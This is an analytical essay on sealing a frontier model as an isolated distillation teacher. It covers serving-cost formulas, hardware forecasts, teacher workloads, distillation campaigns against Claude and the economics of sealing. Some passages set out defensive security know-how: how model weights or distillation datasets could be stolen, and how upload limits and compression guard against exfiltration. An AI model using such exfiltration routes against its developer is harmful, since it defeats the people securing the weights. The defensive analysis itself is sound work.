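DeepSeek R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking are both far smaller than the models at issue here. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek R1 takes up about 2.5 per cent of a GB200 rack's memory, so it gains almost nothing from a rack with more. By the formula above, moving a 20-trillion-parameter model from one GB200 rack to one Vera Rubin rack would halve its cost relative to a model with negligible weights. Combined with the 1.25-fold gain in bandwidth per dollar, this would make its tokens about 2.5 times cheaper. Ibarra and colleagues likewise argue that Vera Rubin suits multi-trillion-parameter models best, and they include Anthropic's Fable 5 among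 these, although Anthropic has not published its size.

Each new generation of racks probably lowers the cost of serving a very large model more than that of serving a small one. If developers stopped making larger models, the cost gap between them would keep narrowing.

### Nesov's forecast for 2028

Nesov estimated that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters, and he forecast about 30 trillion for 2027 and 240 trillion for 2028.

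The racks only set an upper limit in this forecast. To estimate what developers will build, Nesov worked from the amount of computing power they can spend on training:

active parameters = √(training operations ÷ (6 × training tokens per active parameter))

For 2026, he assumed 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations and 120 tokens per active parameter, which gives 1.3 trillion active parameters. He then multiplied by 8, his assumed ratio of total to active parameters, to get about 10 trillion in total.

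For 2028, he assumed 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a 30-to-1 ratio of total to active parameters, and 240 training tokens per active parameter. That gives a model with 3.7 trillion active parameters, which would need about 900 trillion training tokens, 4.5 times as many as he thinks exist. To make up for the shortage, he increased both the number of active parameters and the number of passes over the data by a factor of √4.5, or 2.1. The model then has 7.9 trillion active parameters and about 240 trillion in total.

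His forecast and his limits on model size depend on these assumptions:

- Developers train for three months at 40 per cent of their chips' peak speed, using 300 megawatts for a 2026 model, 1 gigawatt for a 2027 model and 3 gigawatts for a 2028 model.
- Developers have up to 200 trillion different tokens to train on, and can repeat them a few times.
- The best number of training tokens per active parameter is 40 for a dense model, three times that at a ratio of 8, and six times that at a ratio of 30.
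- Developers keep the ratio of total to active parameters at about 8 through 2027, then raise it to 30.
- Developers store weights at 4 bits. At 8 bits, every limit on model size would halve.
- Each expert layer fits within one scale-up system, and time spent on arithmetic and communication doesn't slow decode much.
- Customers want 80 tokens per second by the memory calculation alone, which might mean 60 in practice.
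- A new type of rack becomes common enough to matter about a year after its release.

The change in ratio accounts for most of the growth between 2027 and 2028. If developers stayed at 8, the same calculation would give a 2028 model about 9 trillion active and 75 trillion total parameters. It isn't clear that they will want the higher ratio, because the formula that Sarkar and colleagues fitted implies that inactive parameters help less as models grow. Nesov's figure of 40 tokens per parameter for dense models is also a long extrapolation from Meta's work on Llama 3 405B, which used about one five-hundredth of the training compute he assumes for 2028.

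Even the forecast's starting point is uncertain, because no developer has confirmed a 10-trillion-parameter model. The forecast is best read as one reasoned account of how large models could get if money, data and hardware are all available on time.

### Delayed racks and scarce memory

The 240-trillion-parameter model depends on a rack that NVIDIA hasn't shipped. Nesov expected NVIDIA to release the Rubin Ultra rack, called Kyber, in 2027 and enough of them to be in place by 2028. He assumed 110 terabytes of memory per rack, less than NVIDIA first announced, and calculated that four racks could serve a model with up to 442 trillion parameters.

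In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA had delayed Kyber to 2028 because one of its circuit boards was hard to manufacture. According to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, NVIDIA had also cancelled a fallback design that joined two current racks, after cloud companies objected to it. Tom's Hardware added that NVIDIA had halved the number of computing chiplets in each Rubin Ultra chip from four to two. NVIDIA's largest scale-up system in 2027 might then link no more chips than today's racks.

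NVIDIA denied the delay, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026), which also reported that Taiwanese suppliers thought the problem was unlikely to change NVIDIA's plans for its chips. In November, NVIDIA again said its plans were on track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That was a general statement to investors and didn't establish when Kyber will arrive.

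If SemiAnalysis is right, Nesov's 2028 model moves to 2029 under his own rule of one year from release to wide use. Developers could not easily serve the model on 72-chip racks in the meantime. If each Rubin Ultra chip also has half the memory that Nesov expected, a 72-chip rack would hold about 28 terabytes, and four racks would hold 111, less than the 120 that the model's weights need. A developer could use more racks and accept slower answers, or use Google's or AMD's systems.

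Memory is in short supply. Samsung has sold its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the type of memory Vera Rubin uses. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that Samsung expects the shortage to get worse that year and continue into 2028. Newer types of HBM use larger chips with more layers, which limits how much memory a factory can produce. SK Hynix, another large maker, expects the shortage to last until 2030, and Clubic's *Mauvaise nouvelle* reports that customers have reserved practically all of SK Hynix's output until 2029.

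Memory prices are rising too. Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, relays a Korean newspaper's report that a 36 GB stack could go from $600 to $1,300 in 2027. A Vera Rubin chip has eight stacks, so this would add $5,600 to its cost. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is about 13 cents an hour, or 4 per cent of SemiAnalysis's estimate of $3.57 an hour. If NVIDIA raised its price enough to keep its gross margin of about 75 per cent, the increase would be closer to 14 per cent.

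The limited supply probably matters more than the price of a stack. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said in November that customers renewing rentals of older Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, were paying up to twice their original rate. The article also reports that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60 per cent since its introduction, and that Kress said token prices had fallen nearly 60 per cent since May. Tokens can therefore get cheaper while accelerator time gets more expensive, and a developer short of accelerators still gives up sales when it fills them with a large model's weights.

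Customers are also sending longer texts, which use up the memory that new racks add. Suppose a 10-trillion-parameter model runs on one Vera Rubin rack and its compressed cache takes 60 KB per token. The 15.7 terabytes left after loading the weights can hold the caches for about 33,000 requests of 8,000 tokens each, but only about 260 requests of a million tokens. Chu and colleagues write that HBM alone can't hold the caches that long conversations need between turns, and that NVIDIA has designed a separate storage system for them.

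Longer texts also raise the cost of serving small models, so a developer that wants the derivative model to be much cheaper on long texts has to give it a smaller cache as well as fewer weights.

### Why the penalty returns

A new rack removes almost all of the extra cost of an old model's weights, according to the storage formula, but a larger model brings that cost back. The table uses Nesov's forecasts, including his original dates and memory size for the Rubin Ultra rack, and assumes the longest chain of racks that his speed target allows.

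| Year | Forecast largest model | Racks | Extra cost from its stored weights | Extra cost for a 10-trillion-parameter model on the same racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 trillion | 2 GB200 | 46% | 46% |
| 2027 | 30 trillion | 4 Vera Rubin | 88% | 26% |
| 2028 | 240 trillion | 4 Rubin Ultra | 150% | 5% |

The extra cost of storing a 10-trillion-parameter model almost disappears within two years. But Nesov expects the largest models to grow faster than rack memory, so the extra cost of storing whichever model is largest rises. If developers kept the ratio of total to active parameters at 8, the extra cost for the 75-trillion-parameter model of 2028 would be only about 37 per cent. Developers can therefore choose to limit the extra cost, and it may not keep rising.

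The extra cost of arithmetic in a larger model is harder to avoid. Nesov's 2028 model has six times the active parameters of his 2026 model. He estimated that Vera Rubin does 3.5 times as many operations per second as GB200 for about 1.9 times the hourly cost, which makes each operation 1.8 times cheaper. Reading a prompt would therefore cost 3.3 times as much with the 2028 model as with the 2026 one. He started from Mythos 5's price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and suggested that the 2028 model might sell for $33 and $165.

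That is slightly more than OpenAI charged for GPT-4.5's output tokens, despite three years of hardware improvements, but less than half of what it charged for input tokens. Nesov treated Mythos 5 as his model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, and he thought its current price could already be lower. His estimate still shows how the most capable model can stay expensive while every older model gets cheaper.

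A developer choosing what to serve in 2028 would compare the largest model with a derivative on the same racks. If the derivative resembled the 10-trillion-parameter model of 2026, the largest model would cost six times as much per token when arithmetic limits serving speed. When memory reading is the limit, it would cost about 2.4 times as much if the two models' caches were the same size, and more if its own were larger. These gaps are smaller than the roughly tenfold gap between the two dense models on H100 servers, but the derivative would still be cheaper for any work it can do equally well.

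## The work a sealed teacher still does and what it exposes

A developer that sells only derivatives must still run the teacher that trains them. The fourth premise of the case for sealing is that this work fits on a few isolated machines. Whether it does depends on how much text the teacher must process and generate, and how quickly its outputs must reach the student.

### The teacher's jobs

The teacher's largest job is probably writing training text, such as problems, worked answers and the reasoning behind them. It can also clean up existing text. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation is of this kind and uses a lot of computing to produce a few good training tokens. A developer that throws away most drafts needs the teacher to write several times as much text as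 the student trains on.

The teacher can also grade answers against written criteria, and its developer can use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for this purpose without permission.

The teacher also scores the student's own writing during on-policy distillation.

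Reinforcement learning adds relatively little to the teacher's load, because the teacher can only judge answers. Lambert points out that most of the computing goes into generating them, which the model in training has to do itself.

### Racks and weeks

Nesov's model for 2026 makes a convenient example of a teacher. It has about 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active, and takes 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to pretrain. At two operations per active parameter for each token, writing 5 trillion tokens takes

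2 × (1.3 × 10¹²) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

or 1 per cent of pretraining.

To estimate how many machines this requires, suppose that one GB200 rack can do 3.6 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per second and achieves 20 per cent of that when generating text. This is slightly above Erdil's estimate of 17 per cent for decode, because nobody is waiting for the answers and the developer can always fill the batch. The rack then generates about 28,000 tokens per second, or 17 billion per week. At 4 bits per weight, the teacher takes up 5 TB, so every rack holds a complete copy.

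| Tokens written | Operations | Share of pretraining | Rack-weeks | Racks needed to finish in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.1% | 30 | 3 |
| 5 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1% | 300 | 25 |
| 50 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 10% | 3,000 | 250 |

If the racks ran at 40 per cent of their peak, the rate Nesov assumed for training, the developer would need half as many. Vera Rubin racks, which can do about 3.5 times as much arithmetic, would cut the figure in the middle row to seven racks.

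One hall can hold 25 racks, but that is more than "a few isolated machines". The developer could instead use three racks and wait nearly two years, but it would probably have a better teacher by then. At 50 trillion tokens, the teacher needs its own data centre.

Published examples suggest that fine-tuning a student takes far less than 5 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones with about 4 billion tokens, which one rack could generate in under two days. Lambert says Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens and a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. One rack could generate 200 billion tokens in 12 weeks. If the developer kept only a quarter of the drafts, it would need four racks to produce that set in the same time. The teacher would need to generate trillions of tokens only if it also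 wrote much of the student's pretraining text.

A rack reads tokens faster than it writes them. At the 50 per cent utilisation that Erdil thought possible in prefill, it reads about 69,000 tokens per second. It could grade a million answers of 10,000 tokens each in about 42 hours if each verdict took 200 tokens, or in 92 hours if the teacher also reasoned for 5,000 tokens before each verdict.

The teacher's heaviest reading job is to give probabilities for a student's whole pretraining text. For the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 8B, this would take 3 per cent of the arithmetic used to pretrain the teacher, or 30 racks for 12 weeks. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained some smaller Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that was still being trained. The larger model had to process the text anyway, so the extra work was presumably small. But this method requires the student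 to train beside the teacher, before the developer has had a chance to isolate the teacher.

The fourth premise therefore holds well for fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, but much less well for pretraining. It also covers only the period after the teacher's own training. During that training, the weights were on thousands of chips, and the developer has to erase those copies or isolate that cluster too.

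### How closely each job ties the teacher to the student

Writing text in bulk suits isolation best, because the developer can keep the teacher disconnected the whole time it runs. *TALAS* (2026) applies the same principle to models that turn sentences into lists of numbers for comparing their meaning. The teacher runs once over the training data, the system stores the results, and the student trains without calling the teacher again.

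Grading works the same way if the developer only wants to filter a dataset. In reinforcement learning, the student can't learn from an answer until the teacher has scored it, so the teacher has to reply throughout training, though its replies can be very short.

On-policy scoring is harder to isolate. *MOPD* (2026), which combines several specialised teachers, describes a typical arrangement:

1. The student writes many answers at once.
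2. As soon as one answer is finished, the training system sends it to the teacher for that subject. Each teacher runs as a separate service outside the training system.
3. The teacher reads the answer and returns the logarithm of its probability for each token, or a short list of the likeliest tokens.
4. The student keeps writing other answers in the meantime.

The teacher added almost no measurable time to the training because it works while the student writes. This setup keeps the teacher's weights off the training machines, but it needs a two-way connection that stays open until training ends. A developer could instead collect the student's answers and score them once a week. But the student would have changed by the time the scores came back, so the method would lose some of the benefit of training on the student's current mistakes.

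*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that keeps all the teachers' weights in central storage and loads them into the student's training cluster when needed, with each machine holding a part. The system supports a practically unlimited number of teachers, each with possibly trillions of parameters. The final training stage in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) used more than 40 teachers, and the developers could change which ones were active during the run. This is efficient, but isolating the teachers would also mean isolating the storage and the whole training cluster.

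The table compares the jobs for 500 billion tokens in 12 weeks. It counts only copies loaded on running machines, so a backup would add one to each row.

| Job | Copies of the teacher's weights | Connection to the student's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Writing training text | 3 | None while the teacher runs; finished files go out afterwards |
| Filtering a dataset by grading it | 1 or 2 | Answers go in and scores come out, in batches |
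| Giving probabilities for fixed text | 1 | Text goes in once, and large files come out |
| On-policy scoring by a separate service | 1 | Open in both directions throughout training |
| On-policy scoring inside the training cluster | At least 1, in parts across many machines | Teacher and student share machines and storage |

On-policy scoring needs fewer copies of the teacher than writing text does, but a much closer connection to the training cluster. The connection probably matters more for security, because extra racks in one guarded hall add little risk, while a permanent link gives an attacker on the training cluster a possible route to the teacher.

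The developer could instead move the student into the enclave, the isolated site that holds the teacher. If the student has 100 billion active parameters, writing 500 billion tokens and training on them takes about 4 × 10²³ operations, less than a third of what the teacher uses to read them. Two racks could do all of this work, including the teacher's reading, in about nine weeks, assuming the same utilisation as before for reading and writing and 40 per cent for training. The developer could pretrain the student elsewhere, bring it in for this stage and take out only the finished model.

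People may be a bigger obstacle than hardware. Researchers make changes during a training run, and DeepSeek's team adjusted the teachers, the mix of data and the number of simultaneous requests. The SL5 draft allows only tested and signed code in a weight enclave, so each adjustment would need approval unless researchers had a set of controls that the developer had approved in advance.

Another option is to use two teachers. The sealed model writes text to train a mid-sized model, which then does the on-policy scoring on the ordinary training cluster. This adds a step in which quality can be lost, but it requires no live connection to the strongest model. The strongest model may not be the best choice for scoring anyway. Lambert's later post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* reports that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers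 and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising one.

### What comes out of the enclave

The amount of data a teacher sends out varies enormously with the method. Sending a score for every token in the vocabulary takes so much space that developers look for smaller alternatives. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) keeps only the scores of the most likely tokens at each position. Other methods send the teacher's hidden state, the last list of numbers it computes before it scores the vocabulary. The training system then computes the scores using a copy of the teacher's output head, its final set of weights.

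The savings are large. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) ran teacher and student on separate chips and sent 2,560 numbers per token instead of 151,936. *Building Telecom Language Models with RSOD* (2026) handled about 68 GB of hidden states in a complete training run, instead of the 1.5 TB that full scores for its 2.9 million generated tokens would have taken.

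The following table gives estimated amounts for a large teacher. The estimates assume a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, hidden states as wide as Kimi K3's (7,168 numbers), two bytes per number and three bytes per token ID.

| What the teacher sends for each token | Size per token | Total for 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Its probability for the token the student chose | 2 bytes | 40 GB |
| Written text | about 4 bytes | 80 GB |
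| The 20 likeliest tokens and their probabilities | 100 bytes | 2 TB |
| Hidden state | 14 KB | 290 TB |
| Scores for the whole vocabulary | 300 KB | 6,000 TB |

The teacher's weights take up 5 TB and would take about 15 months to send at the SL5 draft's illustrative limit of one megabit per second. A dataset of 20 billion tokens is over 60 times smaller and would take about a week, so size gives it little of the protection it gives the weights.

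A thief who took the dataset would have the developer's questions, its best answers and the full reasoning behind them. Lambert says good questions are now often the hardest part to get. The dataset would also be better training material than an outsider can collect from the public service, because Anthropic, for one, shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning to make copied transcripts less useful. But to use the dataset, the thief would still need a capable base model, enough accelerators to train it and the skill to do it well.

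A student would learn more per token from stored probabilities. Lambert notes that outsiders can't distil in this stricter sense from a public API, because it doesn't provide the right information. A stolen file of probabilities would remove that barrier, but only for the texts it covers and mainly for a model that splits text into the same tokens.

Hidden states are of little use without the output head. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which the training machines hold a copy of each teacher's output head. For the teacher in the table, the head would have about 1.1 billion parameters, or 0.01 per cent of the total, so almost none of the model leaves the enclave. But the training machines then hold everything needed to recover the teacher's full probabilities, and the developer has to guard those machines accordingly.

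Of these products, only the student's weights work as soon as someone loads them. A thief would get roughly what customers pay for and could remove the safeguards. The developer already puts copies of the student on all its serving machines, so the copy that leaves the enclave adds little risk. Access to weights can also expose some of the innovations used to create them, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. If the student has the same design as the teacher, a thief learns something about the teacher too.

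None of these products contains the teacher. It is uncertain how much of the teacher's ability someone could rebuild from them, and most of the evidence comes from cases in which companies were accused of copying Claude through its public service.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In June, Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic had written to two US senators, attributing to Alibaba another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

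The reported counts kept growing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot from May to July, which partly overlaps with the period in the letter. Some of Moonshot's exchanges were its own customers' requests, which it had passed on to Claude. These are Anthropic's own counts, and the company has a commercial and political interest in the subject. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

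Lambert guessed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which puts the February total for MiniMax and Moonshot at 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. The larger campaigns were therefore at least as big as the datasets a sealed teacher would write for fine-tuning. A thief who stole one of those datasets would get at once what these companies needed months and thousands of accounts to collect.

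Lambert doubts that the copied answers made a decisive difference. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, while the amount MiniMax and Moonshot collected could meaningfully improve a model's later training. But researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, and it is hard to predict when this will happen. In his later post, he argues that copied answers help most when a model enters a new field, such as advanced physics, because they give it a first set of examples. After that, the company still has to do a lot of data generation, filtering and reinforcement learning, and he expects distillation's relative contribution to keep shrinking.

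Epoch AI is slightly more optimistic, though it calls the evidence patchy. It estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a company needs severalfold, but probably not the tenfold that would close the gap with the richest developers. The result also depends on the student's size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Its student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 and 62.1 per cent, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 and 33.8. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

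NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) takes the opposite view. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development and says it greatly shortens their work and lowers its cost. The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but are weaker evidence of how much they gained from it.

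The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect as a teacher, given the timing. Fable went on sale in June and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in the last weeks of training.

Anthropic reports that distillation greatly improved a model's programming, reasoning and tool use in its own research, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help someone reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, removing dangerous topics from a training set isn't enough to make it safe if it leaks, and a developer should guard the set almost as carefully as a model.

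Anthropic says all of the campaigns targeted models on general sale, and that it saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. This suggests that closing a model to the public prevents most copying through the API. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and at least one company did try to copy Fable's cyber abilities. Anthropic says the company, Zhipu, gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

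Outsiders can still distil from a sealed teacher's student and obtain some of the teacher's capabilities, perhaps with only a modest loss at each step. Lambert mentions a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes this largely to good internal distillation from Opus. When a student is that good, sealing the teacher does little to keep its capabilities from people who train on the student's answers.

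### Limiting outgoing data

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that developers should use the large size of model weights to protect them. If a developer strictly limits the total data that can leave its machines, even an intruder who controls every computer inside can't send the weights out. Staff would only have to count the data passing through a few cables, which is far simpler than keeping all the software free of flaws. The developer could install several independent counters and use cables that physically can't carry data faster than the limit allows.

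This works only if the model's legitimate output is small compared with its weights. To test this, Greenblatt imagined a GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights writing a short book for every person on Earth, or about 800 trillion tokens. If the developer could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, the output would be 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights.

His compression method uses a weaker model on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model predicts each token, and the system sends only enough information to correct the prediction:

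bits needed for a token = −log₂(probability the weaker model gave it)

A token takes 0.15 bits to encode if the weaker model gave it a 90 per cent probability, and 4.3 bits if the model gave it 5 per cent. The weaker model should imitate the stronger one as closely as possible, and its theft should do little harm. A derivative suits this role well because its developer trained it to imitate the teacher and already keeps it outside the enclave.

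Fabien Roger tested the compression for Greenblatt with pairs of small Pythia models. He trained the smaller model of each pair on the larger one's answers and got below 1 bit per token. The larger model always output its most likely token, which makes answers easier to predict. The results improved with bigger pairs, but Greenblatt thought the rate was unlikely to fall below 0.1 bits per token without further measures.

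At 1 bit per token, the scheme works for a sealed teacher but not for a popular model. In a second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported traffic, Greenblatt put GPT-6's output at about 200 trillion tokens in six months. That would be 25 TB, five times the size of the 10-trillion-parameter teacher's weights. The teacher's own 5 trillion tokens would take up about 0.6 TB, an eighth of the size of its weights. They would take up 20 TB uncompressed, so a developer that needs a dataset this large outside the enclave has to compress it.

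Most of this output can stay near the teacher. Greenblatt proposes an inner data centre that holds the weights, a neighbouring one for approved researchers and an outer one that serves customers, with limits on how much data leaves each of the first two. A sealed teacher could write its dataset in the inner data centre and the student could train in the second, so only the student's weights would have to leave the site. A student with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each is 500 GB, a tenth of the teacher's 5 TB. For each release, the developer could set the limit on the second data centre slightly above 500 GB, but a company that releases several models every few months would soon let out as much data as the teacher's weights contain.

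Rejected drafts can also stay inside. Greenblatt suggests keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside too, but that won't help if the student has to train on the reasoning.

The distillation method also affects how much data the teacher sends out. Suppose the teacher scores 500 billion of the student's tokens in 12 weeks. If it returns only its probability for each token, it sends 1 TB, a fifth of the size of its weights. If it returns the 20 likeliest tokens, it sends 50 TB. If it returns hidden states, it sends about 7,200 TB, which requires a link of roughly 1 GB per second. That link could carry the complete weights in under an hour and a half, so a limit on outgoing data would be useless. A developer that wants to exchange hidden states should therefore keep the student on the teacher's side of the limit.

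Greenblatt gave a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could, fairly cheaply, prevent thieves from taking the weights unless they defeated physical security. He gave a 60 per cent chance that compressing outputs and limiting uploads would be a useful defence even without that guarantee. He wrote the post in about four hours, isn't a security expert and hadn't asked one to review it. His main uncertainty was how many tokens a model would generate per parameter, a number that the developer of a sealed teacher can largely decide.

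An intruder could compress the weights, so the limit needs a generous margin. Greenblatt expected customers to notice if someone tampered with a model's answers, but hardly anyone reads a training set of billions of tokens, so the developer would need automatic checks instead.

An intruder could also use the model without copying it. Unauthorised use should be easier to spot on a sealed teacher than on a public service, because the developer schedules every job and can compare the computing time with the work it ordered. But measuring the data sent over the cables does not stop somebody from carrying the weights out of the building, so the enclave still needs guards, searches and a very short list of people who may enter.

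## What sealing the largest model would cost a lab

A lab that seals its largest model has to pay for isolated machines and guards, and it gives up what customers would have paid to use the model. It also frees the accelerators that would have served those customers. Whether sealing is cheap depends on how the value of those accelerators compares with the security costs and lost revenue.

### The formula

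cost of sealing = L − H × v + D + I + F

Each term covers one year and compares sealing with what the developer would otherwise have done.

- **L** is the lost revenue: what customers would have paid for the large model, minus what the same customers pay for the student instead.
- **H** is the number of accelerator-hours freed: the hours the large model would have used, minus the hours the student needs to serve the customers who accept it.
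- **v** is the value of one freed hour.
- **D** is the cost of training the student, which is zero if the developer would have trained it anyway.
- **I** is the cost of isolation, including machines, buildings, guards and slower research.
- **F** is the value of what the developer would have learned from customers using the large model.

L has to be lost revenue because profit is already net of accelerator costs. A developer that entered lost profit and then subtracted H × v would count the same hours twice.

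With the earlier figures, a freed chip-hour is worth $10 if customers are waiting to use the student model, $2 if the developer can return the chip, and almost nothing if the developer must pay for the chip anyway. Only one of these values applies to each hour.

F is the hardest term to estimate. A developer can learn from the student's users which jobs they bring and where the student fails, but not how the large model fails on work that only it can attempt. Anthropic evidently expected to learn from real use of Mythos Preview, since it promised in *Claude Project Glasswing* to share the lessons of its partners' security work with the whole industry.

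### Three cases

The cases below use the models from the earlier examples and these invented assumptions:

- The large model sells for $8 per million tokens and the student for $4. Anthropic has the same ratio between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.
- Customers for 70 per cent of the large model's tokens accept the student and use as many tokens as before. The rest leave.
- The student produces 2.5 million tokens per accelerator-hour.
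- D and I together come to $100 million a year. F is left out.

The dense model has 4 trillion parameters, runs on H100 servers and has few buyers. The sparse model also has 4 trillion parameters, 500 billion of them active, and is on general sale. On groups of eight H100 servers, the sparse model needs about 4.1 times as much accelerator time per token as its student. On one system with 20,000 GB of fast memory, it needs only 1.22 times as much.

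| | Dense, few buyers | Sparse, H100 servers | Sparse, one large system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold per year | 2 trillion | 100 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Revenue from the large model | $16 million | $800 million | $800 million |
| Revenue from customers who accept the student | $6 million | $280 million | $280 million |
| Lost revenue (L) | $10 million | $520 million | $520 million |
| Accelerator-hours freed (H) | 5 million | 137 million | 21 million |
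| Cost of sealing if a freed hour saves $2 | $100 million | $346 million | $578 million |
| Cost of sealing if a freed hour earns $10 | $60 million | −$750 million | $412 million |

For the dense model, the net cost of sealing depends mainly on the cost of isolation, because the lost sales are small and the freed accelerators are worth at least about as much. A developer might well stop selling such a model anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In that case L and H are both zero, and sealing costs only the extra money needed to guard the model.

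For the sparse model on H100 servers, whether sealing makes or loses money depends on the value of accelerator time. The developer gains $750 million by using that time to run the student during a chip shortage, but loses $346 million if chips are plentiful. Sealing breaks even when each freed accelerator hour is worth about $4.50.

On the large system, lost revenue is the deciding factor in what sealing would cost. The same model now earns more per accelerator-hour than its student, so even if customers are queuing for the student, serving them with the freed hours can't make up for the lost sales. For the lab to break even, each freed accelerator-hour would have to be worth about $30.

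During a shortage, the 70 per cent makes no difference, because somebody else buys any hour that the large model's customers don't want. When chips are plentiful, sealing the model on the large system still costs about $480 million even if every customer accepts the student, because those customers now pay half as much. The developer would have to sell the student for about $7.80 per million tokens to cover the lost sales.

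These results give a rough test for other models. During a shortage, a large model that sells for twice the student's price is worth sealing if it needs more than about 2.25 times as much accelerator time per token as the student, assuming the same sales and fixed costs. A 20-trillion-parameter model on one Vera Rubin rack is fairly close to that threshold, since the earlier storage formula gives 1.93 times the student's accelerator time before counting any extra arithmetic.

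### Selling less without sealing

Most of the $750 million gain on H100 servers comes from selling fewer of the large model's tokens, which the developer can do without sealing the model.

During a shortage, the large model has to earn $10 per accelerator-hour to match the student, which requires a price of about $16.50 per million tokens. Suppose customers for 5 of the 100 trillion tokens would pay $25 per million. Serving only those customers brings in $125 million and uses 8.25 million accelerator-hours, which would have earned $82.5 million with the student. The developer is about $42 million better off than if it served nobody with the large model, and it doesn't need an isolated site. Compared with this option, sealing costs up to $142 million.

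A higher price drives away the customers who value the model least. Those who remain pay the most for each hour of accelerator time, so a lab loses the most revenue per hour when it gives up the last few per cent of traffic. It may therefore make more money by serving very few tokens from its largest model than by serving none. Sealing the model makes commercial sense only when nobody will pay enough to cover the accelerator time and the trouble of keeping the service running.

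Serving even a few requests is much less secure than serving none, because every site that answers requests needs at least one full set of weights, and probably a spare, however little traffic it gets. Cutting traffic by 95 per cent may leave the number of sites unchanged.

### Mythos Preview on other companies' clouds

Claude Mythos Preview came close to the rationed service in this example, because it was expensive and Anthropic chose who could use it. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which would buy up to 800 billion output tokens at $125 per million. One GB200 rack could generate that many in about 47 weeks, if Mythos Preview resembled the 10-trillion-parameter teacher in the earlier workload estimate. Serving customers who want quick answers takes more racks than running a teacher through a queue of work, but the subsidised use would probably still have fitted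 in one small data hall.

Anthropic nevertheless offered Claude Mythos Preview through its own service and three cloud companies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced it in one region, Northern Virginia, and only for an initial list of organisations. On the same day, Google Cloud vice president Gerstenhaber (2026) announced a private preview for selected customers. Amazon and Google therefore probably each had at least one serving copy in their data centres, though neither announcement describes the machines.

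A model's listing in a cloud provider's catalogue doesn't prove that the provider has a copy of it, as Microsoft's cloud shows. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two kinds of hosting for customers of Foundry, Microsoft's service for using AI models. A model "hosted on Azure" runs on Microsoft's infrastructure, while a model "hosted on Anthropic" runs on Anthropic's. All the Fable and Mythos models on the current list are available only as "hosted on Anthropic", while Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are available both ways.

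Mythos Preview is no longer on that list, but Microsoft listed it while Claude in Foundry was still in preview. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* says that hosting on Anthropic was previously called the Foundry Preview. So Microsoft's customers could probably use Mythos Preview without a copy of it on Microsoft's machines.

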